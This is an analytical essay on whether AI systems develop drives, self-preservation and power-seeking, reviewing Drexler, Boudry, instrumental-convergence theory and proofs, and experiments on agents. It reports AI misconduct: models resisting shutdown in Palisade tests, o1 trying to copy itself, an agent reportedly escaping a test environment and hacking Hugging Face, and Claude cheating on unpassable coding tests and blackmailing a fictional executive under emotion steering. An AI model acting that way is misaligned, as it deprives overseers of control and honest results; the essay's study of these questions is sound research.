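Zador, LeCun and Pinker wrote before chatbots became popular. The engineer Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, starts his argument from how developers build AI systems now. *The Resource Frame* (Drexler, 2026) revises an essay he published two months earlier as *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*.

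Drexler argues that natural selection and training select for different things. Natural selection acts on whole organisms, so every animal alive today inherited its abilities from ancestors that survived long enough to reproduce. Training keeps whatever reduces a network's errors on tasks, and engineers keep the designs, data and methods that produce useful systems. Nobody scores a system on whether it will keep running. Drexler points out that even when training rewards a program for winning a game, it doesn't train the program to want to play often, or to play at all.

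He also thinks that many AI products contain nothing that could have a survival drive. A single request may start dozens of specialised models, which do their parts and stop. Copies of a system can share what each has learned, but then the knowledge lasts rather than an individual.

Drexler calls the usual result "responsive agency", meaning that a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role. He accepts that AI systems can also pursue goals, including survival, if they imitate human text or designers give them lasting goals. He calls this "contingent agency" because it depends on particular choices about training and design. In an animal, by contrast, survival and reproduction organise everything else. Drexler therefore expects unwanted goals in AI systems to be easier to correct than an animal's drives.

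### Two kinds of goal

Boudry, who had reached similar conclusions before he read Drexler, blames much of the dispute on the word "goal". In *What Does AI Want?* (July 2026), he describes the goals of organisms as bundles of non-negotiable drives that hold across situations and go with a sense of self and a deep urge to stay alive. He says a program's goals are narrow targets that depend on context and involve no self. In an essay for Human Progress, he writes that a chess program "wants" to win in a loose sense, but no chess program resists being switched off just before it delivers checkmate.

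Boudry also thinks that real goals require something to be at stake. A moth knows nothing about deception, but if its wing markings fool birds, the genes for those markings spread. When a deployed language model gives a user false information, its future doesn't depend on whether the user believes it. Boudry therefore calls this only the appearance of deception, just as a chatbot's declaration of love is only the appearance of romance. He says these systems will "sit there impassively until the end of time" if nobody asks them anything.

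### Three claims of different strength

These arguments can seem to support a single conclusion, but they bear on three separate claims about a mind that did not evolve:

- It would have no human-like drives, such as an urge to dominate or a fear of death.
- It would have no drives of any kind.
- It would have no goals except those that people assign to it.

A machine with a powerful urge to tidy rooms would be consistent with the claim that a mind that did not evolve lacks human-like drives, but not with the claim that it lacks drives of any kind. If the machine's makers had deliberately given it this urge, it would also have only assigned goals.

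Zador, LeCun and Pinker mainly support the claim about human-like drives. Their argument shows that making a machine cleverer would not by itself make it ambitious. But if intelligence supplies no goals, it doesn't rule any out either, and a ruthless machine could be as clever as a harmless one. To show that a machine would have no ambition at all, they must also appeal to its lack of an evolutionary past, which removes only one possible source of ambition. Ambition could also come from human text, rewards in training or deliberate design.

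The animal examples also show only that a clever creature can lack one particular drive. Female elephants may not compete for rank, but they flee from danger and defend their calves. Boudry approvingly quotes a version of Pinker's remark about women, then admits in a footnote that women also have an instinct for self-preservation and don't let other people rewrite their life goals. These examples can't show what a mind that didn't evolve would be like, because all these creatures evolved.

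Drexler's argument is better evidence because it concerns training itself. It gives a good reason to doubt that training on tasks would produce a survival drive as pervasive as an animal's. But he also compares AI development to the breeding of domestic animals, which counts against the claim that a trained system would have no drives at all. Shepherds bred border collies to be useful, not to survive in the wild, yet a collie without sheep may try to herd children. The comparison is loose, because breeders started with a wolf's hunting drives, whereas a neural network starts from random numbers. Still, Drexler expects selection to favour AI systems that please people, and warns that this could do great harm. A chatbot that flatters users even when they ask for honest criticism has a drive, because its push towards approval is lasting and doesn't depend on reasoning.

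This is compatible with most of Drexler's essay, where he says only that survival drives don't arise by default. His original title, *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, is a much stronger claim.

*Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on a blog about computational complexity, defends the stronger claim. It argues that a computer only follows simple instructions, and that any goal-directed behaviour in an AI system is a property of its training, not evidence of independent agency. Several readers objected that human brains may also work by computation. If they do, following simple rules can't by itself rule out having desires. Tracing a behaviour to training doesn't rule them out either, just as a mother still loves her baby even though natural selection explains why.

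Drexler also argues that people who fear AI have the heavier burden of proof. He says they have to show that every sufficiently capable system becomes a dangerous agent, while he has to show only that some designs avoid this. However, his opponents do not need to show that much, because a few powerful systems with dangerous goals could cause a disaster even if safer designs were available. The existence of safe designs supports Bostrom's statement that an artificial mind *need not* have human-like motives, but not a prediction that it *would not* have them.

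### Assigned goals and learned goals

In the exchange about the article he wrote with Zador, LeCun expected autonomous machines to have built-in objectives that people would set. He thought these would be easier to control than human motives, because engineers could change a machine's objectives directly. The AI researcher Stuart Russell replied that engineers often set the wrong objective. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook had stopped trying to maximise clicks several years earlier, and Russell took this as proof of his point. Facebook's system had pursued the goal people gave it, but that goal turned out not to be what they wanted.

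A system can also learn a goal that nobody assigned. In work published in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player crosses a level full of obstacles. The program earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right during training. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the program often ran past it to the far right. It still steered around obstacles to get there, which is some reason to call this a goal rather than a habit. Drexler could call it contingent agency and recommend more varied training, which did help. Even so, the result is a counterexample to the claim that machines pursue only the goals people assign.

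### Agents without a task

Boudry's claim that AI systems wait to be asked is true of a language model by itself, because the network computes nothing until a program gives it input. But developers increasingly combine models with programs that keep them running. Shivam's *Chatbots to always-on AI* describes OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, two agents released in 2026 that keep working on a project after the user leaves. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) is a guide to agents that run indefinitely and decide how and when to act. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026), Wired reported that OpenAI was testing a mode in which its coding agent would create follow-up tasks for itself until someone put it to sleep.

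Many of these agents still spend most of their time waiting. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents* explains that on the company's service, a message, an email or a scheduled alarm wakes the agent, which does its work and goes back to sleep. Laude Institute's *Headlong* (2026), a joint project with MIT, instead keeps an agent producing thoughts about whatever the agent picks as interesting, even when nobody has sent it anything.

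What an agent does when it is running without a task shows more about its motives than whether it is running at all. An alarm clock can wake an agent or a person, but it doesn't give either one a motive. Inactivity doesn't prove that a motive is missing, since a sleeping woman still wants to keep her job.

In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models access to realistic files from public services, such as a city's budget proposals and a hospital's staffing records. In 1,800 runs, the instructions were as open as "Do what you want." The agents nearly always read the files, but in 80.3% of runs they wrote nothing and continued until they reached the 50-turn limit or ran out of time. In 18.7% of runs, the agent produced a document or a task of its own choosing. In 32.4% of runs, the agent stated that it needed an instruction. When the researchers instead asked for a short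 summary of the files, 86% of runs produced something.

This supports Boudry less strongly than it appears to, because most of the models were small or old, and they had no way to ask anyone a question. They also differed greatly. Under the open instructions, one model never produced anything, while another did in 90% of runs, although much of its output was empty boilerplate.

Other experiments found much more activity. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each, telling them they had no task and could do what they wanted. The agents started projects in seven runs, such as designing a search algorithm based on ant trails. In four runs they experimented on themselves, and in the other seven they philosophised about their own nature. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 chose projects every time, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 chose philosophy every time.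 Szeider attributes these patterns to the models' training data and design, not to self-awareness. But nobody assigned the activities, and a preference that recurs in all three of a model's runs is hard to attribute to chance.

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, left 13 agents running Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for 30 hours each. The agents built towers, drew patterns with blocks and tested how far they could throw things. One threw a ring into the sea, gave up on it and built a heart as a memorial. Another spent most of its time making pictures, including a butterfly and a sailboat, and never climbed onto a raised platform. Curiosity was useful to the agents, as it was to the simulated bird looking for worms. After their time on the island, they generally did better than newcomers at tasks such as building a tall tower.

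But the researchers had supplied some of that curiosity. The agents read a file that described them as curious and easily bored, and a program prompted them to continue whenever they stopped. Some agents occasionally answered these prompts with only a full stop and did nothing else.

The set-up can change the behaviour of a single model too. Claude Sonnet 4 was active in all three of its runs in Szeider's study, but it produced a document or chose a task in only 32.2% of its open-ended runs in Kozachek and Srivastava's. Szeider told agents that they had to choose what to explore, and he used a broader measure that counted reflection as activity.

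Instructions can also make an agent passive. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for about twelve weeks with internet access and a limited budget. The original software's instructions described each agent as a personal assistant with no independent goals and said it should not seek to preserve itself. The agents rarely started anything on their own. When the researchers deleted those instructions and described the agents as artificial life, self-started activity rose steeply. They also made other changes, so they can't say how much of the rise came from the new wording.

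Even then, the agents were poor at keeping themselves running. Each use of the model cost money, and an agent that ran out would stop for good. None earned enough to replace its starting funds, so the researchers gave them an allowance of $15 a day. One agent made $5 by selling a book of its essays. The agents failed partly because few websites let an AI agent open an account or earn money. But Masumori and colleagues also found that a model that solves assigned problems well is much worse at finding the problems it must solve to keep running.

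These experiments support the view that current agents lack anything like an animal's survival drive, but not the view that a mind does nothing until someone gives it a task. How an agent acts when left free to choose depends heavily on its training and on a few sentences of instructions, either of which can make it active or passive.

The same agents complicate Drexler's point about the lack of a lasting self. Each time an OpenLife agent woke, the model remembered nothing, but it read notes it had left for itself. One agent named itself sami and began its notes by greeting the next self to wake up. Temporary parts can also serve a lasting aim, as when a company pursues the same plan for decades while its staff come and go.

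### Whether long tasks require wanting

Some AI researchers say that a system wants an outcome, in the sense that matters for predicting its behaviour, if it keeps steering towards that outcome whatever gets in the way. They therefore expect any system that can complete long, unpredictable tasks to have wants. For example, an agent told to open a bakery by June might lose its premises in February, have its ventilation plans rejected in March and receive a broken oven in April. No plan made in January could have covered all of this, so the agent has to deal with each problem and keep pursuing the same goal. On this view, early chatbots seemed to want little because they were bad at such tasks.

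Critics reply that persistence on an assigned task is not a motive of the agent's own. An agent that works out every morning how best to get a bakery open could just as easily work out how to close it if the owner asked, because its goal comes from the owner's instructions. A machine that seized power for its own ends would need a goal that people couldn't change so easily.

Defenders of the first view have two answers. First, they say that even if the language model wants nothing, it is only part of the system that acts in the world. That whole system, which includes the model's memory and the program that keeps running it, steers towards an open bakery. Second, they say that training on hard tasks may produce some goal besides the assigned one. An accountant who works late on a client's taxes wants something, but it may be her fee or her reputation rather than the client's refund.

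The CoinRun program shows that training can produce a goal that nobody assigned, but it doesn't show that skill at long tasks requires such a goal. Persistence alone doesn't show that a model has a goal either. When Kozachek and Srivastava asked for a short summary, one model finished in three turns, while a weaker one rewrote its summary for all fifty, probably because it didn't notice that it had finished.

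A better test is to cancel the task. If the agent stops when the owner gives up on the bakery, it was pursuing her goal. If it keeps looking for premises, openly or in secret, it has acquired a goal of its own. Long-running agents can pass this test and still do things nobody asked for, because a long task leaves them to choose many of the steps.

One of Boudry's readers replied that an agent running OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The reader argued that the agent needed no malice to do this, only great skill at pursuing the path it was on. If so, people supplied the agent's final goal, and the agent chose the break-in as a means to it. The claim that machines have only assigned goals could then be true of their final goals but false of their instrumental ones.

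## The view that almost any goal leads to self-preservation

An agent may protect itself without wishing to live, just as it can break out of a test environment without wishing for freedom. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems will tend to protect themselves and gather resources unless their makers counteract these tendencies. He thought an AI with a harmless goal could still behave harmfully. Even a chess computer that aims only to win has a reason to stay switched on until the game is over.

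Boudry correctly observes that no chess program resists being switched off before checkmate, but this doesn't refute the argument, which is about agents that know they can be switched off and can act to prevent it. Existing chess programs represent only the board and the pieces, so they can't take being switched off into account.

Bostrom expects agents with very different final goals to use some of the same means to reach them. Such agents would try to stay in existence, keep their present goals, improve their reasoning, develop better technology and acquire resources.

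### A delivery robot and its off switch

Suppose a robot earns one point for each parcel it delivers and always chooses the action with the highest expected score. It delivers 40 parcels a day and has five working days left, so it can expect to deliver 200 more. Its owner plans to switch it off permanently tonight. The robot could try to prevent this. Trying would take a quarter of a day, enough time to deliver 10 parcels, and would have a 50% chance of working.

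The robot will deliver no more parcels if it accepts the shutdown, but it can expect to deliver $0.5\cdot(200-10)=95$ if it tries to avoid the shutdown. It therefore tries, based on a calculation that doesn't involve fear.

The answer changes with the owner's plan. In the table below, the owner carries out the plan anyway if the robot's attempt fails.

| The owner's plan | Expected parcels if the robot accepts | Expected parcels if it resists |
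|---|---|---|
| Switch it off for good | 0 | 95 |
| Switch it off for a day for repairs, after which it delivers 60 a day | 240 | 215 |
| Replace it with a robot that delivers 50 a day, whose parcels also count towards its score | 250 | 220 |

The robot has a reason to resist only in the first case. In the other two, shutdown serves its goal, so it should cooperate.

The rest of Bostrom's list follows from the same arithmetic. If the owner reprogrammed the robot to collect litter, it would deliver no more parcels, so by its present goal, reprogramming would be as bad as being switched off. If better route planning let it deliver 50 parcels a day, it would deliver 50 more over the five days. Controlling a second robot might add 200 more.

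But an agent won't pursue everything that would be useful to it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. If the delivery robot lost 100 points for disobeying its owner, resisting would be worth $95-100=-5$, so it would let the owner switch it off. Greater ability isn't always worth having either. Bostrom mentions the young sea squirt, which swims until it finds a rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its own brain.

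A modest goal doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to keep going. Suppose the robot only has to deliver today's 40 parcels and is 99% sure that it has done so. Another check would make it 99.9% sure. If it earns 1 point for success and loses nothing by checking, staying on to check raises its expected score by 0.009 points, and checking again could raise it a little more. Bostrom makes this point about a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Losing 0.01 points per check would be enough to make the delivery robot stop.

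### How this differs from an evolved drive

A parent who decides that saving a child from a burning house is worth the risk still has to overcome a fear of death to go in. The delivery robot has nothing to overcome when shutting down would increase deliveries, because its only reason to stay on was to make more of them.

Fear can also arise without reasoning about goals. A person may freeze on a glass floor even though they know it is safe. The robot, by contrast, protects itself only if it works out that someone may switch it off and that this would reduce its score.

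Bostrom argues that a software agent that can make exact copies of itself need not care about any particular copy. It could accept the deletion of the running copy as long as another continued to pursue the same goal. He thinks that keeping its goals matters more to such an agent than keeping its body or memories.

These differences give an owner more ways to prevent a robot from resisting. For example, she could count a replacement's deliveries toward the robot's score, whereas nobody can remove a person's fear of death by changing a rule. But if she gets the score wrong, a robot that avoids her so it can keep delivering parcels may be just as hard to switch off as one that is afraid.

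### A proof about most reward functions

The delivery robot has a goal that suits the argument. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines whether the argument holds for goals in general. It uses simple worlds in which an agent moves between separate situations and receives a fixed reward in each. A reward function is a rule that sets how much each situation is worth, and the paper considers which course of action would be best under most of the possible reward functions.

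Suppose an agent can settle permanently in a left room, in a right room or switched off. It cares about its average reward over an endless future, so it will settle wherever the reward is highest. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to these three options. Being off gets the highest reward in two of them, so the agent should avoid shutdown in the other four, or two thirds of the assignments. With 1,000 options, one of which is being off, it should avoid shutdown in 999 of every 1,000 assignments.

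Turner and colleagues apply this reasoning to Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. A player who dies at once can only remain on the "game over" screen, but one who survives can reach thousands of other lasting situations. Staying alive is therefore better under most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's usual score.

They also define an agent's power in a situation $s$ as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions $R$:

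$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)$ is the total reward from the best course of action, with each step counting $\gamma$ times as much as the step before. The formula subtracts the reward for the present situation because the agent can no longer affect it, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. If each situation's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that is off has a power of 1/2, because it stays in one situation, whose reward is 1/2 on average. An agent that can settle in either of two situations has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers. If it could choose among nine, its power would be 9/10.

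The result about shutdown depends on several assumptions:

- The world has a finite number of situations, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- The agent always acts in the best possible way for its reward function.
- It cares as much about the distant future as about the present.
- Being off is a single situation that the agent can never leave.
- "Most" gives equal weight to every way of shuffling the same rewards among the situations.

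Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems rarely behave optimally and that designers try to choose good reward functions instead of picking them at random. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the assumption of optimal behaviour and extends the result to many ways of making decisions, provided that changing a setting can redirect the decision-maker from one outcome to another.

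Thorstad objects to treating shutdown as a single situation. He imagines replacing it with Dreamland, a large network of harmless situations, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland contained 98 situations and the rest of the world contained two rooms, 98% of the assignments would favour Dreamland. The reasoning used to predict resistance to shutdown would then imply that the agent would probably choose to enter Dreamland.

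A defender could reply that a sensible agent would see that all 98 situations are much the same and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but he points out that accepting it means giving up the method of counting situations, and with it the original conclusion about shutdown.

This objection seems right about the proof, but it doesn't apply to the delivery robot. The robot would stay out of Dreamland however many situations Dreamland contained, because nobody there needs a parcel. The case for self-preservation is therefore stronger for a known goal that requires the agent's own future work than for an unknown goal picked from all possible goals.

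### Desires drawn at random

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests the general claim differently. He imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires nobody designed, and randomly assigns how much she would like each complete way the world could go. No outcome is favored beforehand, and how much she likes one is independent of how much she likes another.

If Sia faces a single choice between two actions, she is equally likely to prefer either one, even if the choice is between letting someone switch her off and preventing it. Gallow finds only three general tendencies, and none is a tendency to survive.

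One is a preference for actions that leave less to chance. If an action is certain to lead to one outcome, its value to her is a single random number, which could be very high. If it might lead to any of 100 outcomes, its value is an average of 100 random numbers, which will probably be middling. The more certain action is therefore more likely to be the best of several. The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's examples, her chances of choosing each of three actions are 38%, 33% and 29%.

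She also tends to choose actions that give her more choices later. Suppose she sees a different prize on each of five days and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. Her favourite is equally likely to be any of the five, so if she knows them all in advance, there is a four in five chance that she will wait on the first day.

This resembles what Turner and colleagues found, but Gallow denies that it amounts to a desire to survive. He imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Because roulette can lead to many more choices and the safe option to none, a Sia with random desires is more likely to start by playing roulette, other things being equal.

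Finally, Sia tends to preserve her desires. Suppose that she can keep her present desires and then choose between prizes A and B, or change her desires so that she will certainly choose A. If she keeps them, the value of her outcome is the higher of two random numbers. If she changes them, it is a third random number. When all three numbers come from the same range, she has a two in three chance of doing better by keeping her desires.

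*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes even this. It argues that abandoning a goal isn't in itself irrational. A student who stops wanting to be a doctor isn't failing to pursue her goal, because she no longer has it. That seems true if she simply loses interest. But if she still wants to be a doctor and someone offers her a pill that would remove the ambition, taking it would make her less likely to get what she wants now. An agent deciding whether to let someone change its goal is in the same position.

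A weakness in Gallow's approach is that Sia's desires for similar outcomes are unrelated. She might love a world with 199 delivered parcels, hate one with 200 and love one with 201. Engineers would hardly ever design such a goal. They usually want an agent to produce more of something, and the same resources can help such an agent reach many of the outcomes it likes. We can therefore infer little from Gallow's even odds about an agent trained to deliver parcels. Gallow himself doubts that training for a particular task would produce random desires, and accepts the assumption only to test Bostrom's argument.

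### When power-seeking is predictable

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives the general claim more support. He defines an agent's power by the range of probabilities that it can give to different outcomes. If one option allows everything that another allows and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose the first. An agent that survives has more power than one that doesn't, because it could usually produce the same result by doing nothing but could also do other things.

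This differs from Gallow's even odds because Gallow allows an agent to care about *how* an outcome came about. Sia might prefer being switched off to staying on and doing nothing, even if the rest of the world would be the same. Tarsney treats the two as the same outcome. His assumption suits the delivery robot, which cares only about parcels, but not an agent whose designers had taught it to value obeying a shutdown order.

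Most real choices also close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can predict, in every such case, which option an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and makes the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of one outcome to a half and leaves the others at one sixth each.

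| What the agent wants | Value of ruling one outcome out | Value of making one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid one terrible outcome (0) when the other three are fine (1 each) | 1 | 5/6 |
| To get one wonderful outcome (1) when the other three are worthless (0 each) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Which option gives an agent more power depends on its goals. An agent that is easy to please should rule out the terrible outcome, while one that is hard to please should make the wonderful outcome more likely.

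An agent's behavior is easier to predict when it has a good chance of gaining almost complete control over what happens. That much power would help with nearly any goal, so most agents would be tempted to seek it unless they expected to do very well without it or stood to lose a lot by trying. In a world with many powerful rivals, seeking power is risky and rules out other things an agent might want, so we can predict much less from the general argument.

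One person's power also doesn't have to reduce anyone else's. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that each would accept any topping another suggested. Each of them has complete power over the pizza. Conflict arises only when they want different toppings and refuse to give way.

### Tests with real models

Researchers have staged situations in which a language model faces shutdown or replacement. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews several of these tests. In one from 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that requesting the next one would trigger a shutdown.

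OpenAI's o3 acted to prevent the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow it, and in 7 of 100 runs with one. Claude and Gemini models almost always complied under the same conditions. Palisade later made it clearer that allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Most models then resisted less, but xAI's Grok 4 still interfered about 90% of the time.

In 2024, Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o1 a strongly worded goal and let it discover that its developers planned to replace it. It tried to copy itself in about 2% of tests. All these models are more than a year old, and the researchers designed the situations to provoke such behaviour, so the rates don't measure how often models resist in ordinary use. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) suggests that most of the results for twelve of Palisade's models could be evidence against widespread resistance.

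The results have several possible explanations. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) gives the one that fits Omohundro's argument, that a model avoids shutdown because it couldn't finish its task afterwards. Palisade suggests a related one, that a model may learn to get past obstacles because training on mathematics and coding mainly rewards correct final answers. Such a model could resist shutdown without working out that it needs to keep running.

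Alternatively, the models may have misunderstood what the researchers wanted. A model that receives a set of problems and a warning about shutdown might reasonably treat finishing the problems as more important. This could explain why o3 resisted so much less when instructed to allow the shutdown, but not why Grok 4 kept interfering after Palisade had clarified the instructions.

Models might also imitate the many stories in which a machine refuses to let people switch it off. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained models on replies that argued against shutdown because it would mean losing unfinished work and knowledge of the user. They tested the models in 36 new situations, with conversations of up to eight turns. Another model scored how strongly each one tried to preserve itself. One version of the training text produced clearly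 stronger self-preservation than the others. This shows that a model can learn such behaviour from examples, but not that the models in Palisade's tests learned it from fiction.

Palisade found that models resisted shutdown more when told that they would never run again. This is slight evidence against the task-completion explanation, because a model whose only goal is to finish its present task should behave the same whatever happens afterward. But the models may have taken the warning to mean that they would never get another chance to finish the task.

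### How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could separate the explanations by changing one part of the test at a time.

| Change to the test | If the model wants to finish its task | If the instructions were unclear | If the model is imitating stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shutdown comes after the model has finished | Resistance stops | Resistance stops | Resistance may continue |
| The instructions clearly put shutdown before the task | Resistance may continue | Resistance stops | Resistance may continue |
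| An ordinary obstacle blocks the task instead of a shutdown | The model interferes about as often | The model interferes unless the instructions forbid it | The model interferes less often |
| Developers train a similar model without stories of machines that resist | Little change | Little change | Resistance falls |

Letting the system finish its task first is probably the most useful change, because Omohundro's argument depends on the system still having work to do. A delivery robot with no more parcels to deliver and nothing left to check would let its owner switch it off, whereas an animal that has just eaten still runs from a predator.

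*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) mentions two other kinds of test that could help. In one, a model decides whether to replace one piece of software with another, and the researchers vary which of the two is the model itself. If the model favours whichever one it is, it is favouring itself rather than the better product. In the other, a model can protect a different model. If it does so when it doesn't need that model for its task, neither task completion nor concern for its own survival explains the behaviour, and imitation becomes a more likely explanation.

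## The view that training gives machines human-like motives

A language model might resist shutdown because it has learned from stories about machines that resist. It could acquire ambition, fear and kindness from human writing in the same way. The writers' motives came from evolution, so a model trained on their text might end up with similar ones. Step 4 of the argument would then be false of language models even though step 3 is true of them.

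Rewards could also give a machine motives, whether or not it is trained on human text. When developers reward a model for finishing tasks or pleasing users, it may develop a motive to pursue something that merely helped it earn the reward.

### A character made from human text

A model can't predict text well without predicting people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to represent what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. By the end of pretraining, the model can write convincingly for a huge range of characters. On this account, post-training selects and refines one of them, a helpful assistant.

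Marks and his co-authors, who work at Anthropic, attribute beliefs and goals to the assistant character but are wary of attributing them to the network that produces it. Similarly, a reader can say that Hamlet wants revenge without implying that Shakespeare wanted it.

Their best evidence comes from the odd side effects of narrow training. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests, and it began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. The code had nothing to do with either, but someone who secretly puts security holes in a customer's program is more likely than most people to be malicious. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the requests openly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for real bullying and praising the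 child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting.

Models also sometimes write as if they were human. Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when asked why humans crave sugar. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Other slips seem to come from fiction about AI. When researchers started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with half a sentence about hiding a secret goal, the model gave the goal as making paperclips, a stock example in stories of AI takeover. Developers are very unlikely to have rewarded that answer in training.

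A reference to "our bodies" in an explanation of sugar cravings may only be a habit of wording picked up from human writers. The insecure-code experiment is stronger evidence, because training on one kind of task changed the model's behavior in unrelated situations, in the way we would expect if its character had changed.

### Emotion patterns inside a model

An author who writes a frightened character has to keep track of the fear. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the equivalent. Whenever a language model processes a piece of text, its network produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers wanted to find the pattern of activations that goes with each emotion:

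1. They chose 171 emotion words, including "happy", "calm" and "desperate".
2. For each word, the model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics about a character who felt that emotion. It had to convey the emotion without using the word or a direct synonym.
3. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations, starting from the 50th token (a word or part of a word), by which point the emotion should be clear.
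4. They subtracted the average for all the emotions, so that what remained was specific to one of them.

If $\bar a_e$ is the average activation for stories about emotion $e$, the pattern for that emotion is

$$v_e=\bar a_e-\frac{1}{171}\sum_{k=1}^{171}\bar a_k$$

They then removed variation that also showed up in emotionally neutral dialogues.

The patterns respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a cheerful user reported taking Tylenol, feeling great and wanting more. When the stated dose rose from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg, with the rest of the message unchanged, the "terrified" pattern became stronger.

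The researchers also tested whether the patterns affected the model's preferences. They asked the model to choose between every pair of 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating chess players have. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities tended to score high if they activated the "blissful" pattern and low if they activated the "hostile" one.

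That correlation could arise without either pattern influencing the choice. So the researchers used a technique called steering, adding a pattern to the model's activations while it processed the descriptions of half the activities. Adding "blissful" raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen over an unchanged rival half the time would be chosen about 77% of the time after gaining 212 points, and about 15% of the time after losing 303. Across the 35 emotions tested this way, the patterns that correlated with higher scores also tended to raise scores when added.

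### Cheating and blackmail

Sofroniew and colleagues next gave the model seven programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. In one, it had to write a function that added up a list of numbers faster than the programming language allowed. The numbers in the tests rose in equal steps, so the model could pass by checking the first few and applying a formula, but that function would give wrong answers for other lists.

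In the blackmail test, the model worked as an email assistant called Alex at a made-up company. It learned from the company's emails that another AI system would soon replace it and that Kyle Johnson, the executive in charge of the change, was having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the released version too often recognised the scenario as a test and never blackmailed Johnson.

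| Change to the model's activations | Cheated on the list task | Blackmailed Kyle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 22% |
| "Desperate" added | 100% | 72% |
| "Calm" subtracted | 100% | 66% |
| "Desperate" subtracted | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" added | 0% | 0% |

These changes were small, about 5% of the usual size of the activations. The researchers also tried changes of up to 10% in each direction on all seven programming tasks. The cheating rate rose from about 5% when they strongly subtracted "desperate" to about 70% when they strongly added it. For "calm", the rate fell from about 65% to about 10% over the same range.

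Other emotions had less predictable effects. Adding a little anger increased blackmail, but adding a lot made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Subtracting nervousness also increased blackmail, apparently by removing moral hesitation. Adding either happiness or sadness reduced blackmail, so unpleasant emotions in general were not responsible for the increases.

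The patterns could affect the model's behavior without making it sound emotional. With "calm" subtracted, the model filled its reasoning with capital letters and wrote "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL." But with "desperate" added on the list task, it cheated while its reasoning stayed composed, which counts against the idea that steering merely made it write in a desperate style.

The results also bear on why models resist shutdown. The delivery robot has no mood that could alter its decision. In the blackmail test, the rate of blackmail ranged from 0% to 72% even though the emails and the threat stayed the same. Calculation could still have played a part, since desperation can also make a person overestimate how urgent a threat is or how well a drastic plan will work. But an explanation based only on the model's goal and its options omits something that made a large difference.

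### How the patterns differ from human emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues call these effects functional emotions, meaning that the internal patterns influence behaviour much as an emotion would, whether or not the model feels anything. They did not test for feeling, and their results are not evidence for or against it. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the research, compares the model to a method actor whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance.

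The patterns in the model also come and go quickly. They mostly reflect whatever emotion matters for the next few words, whereas a woman who thinks a lion is stalking her stays afraid even when she briefly thinks about something else. When the model writes a story about a grieving widow, the patterns reflect the widow's grief. The model uses the same patterns for the user, the assistant and any fictional character.

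The researchers looked for a more lasting state by training a detector on conversations in which a character hid an emotion or talked about something unrelated to it. The detector worked well on similar conversations, but on ordinary documents its responses were weak, and the passages that triggered them had little emotional content. A model can use earlier text whenever it produces a new word, so it may recreate an emotion repeatedly without storing a mood.

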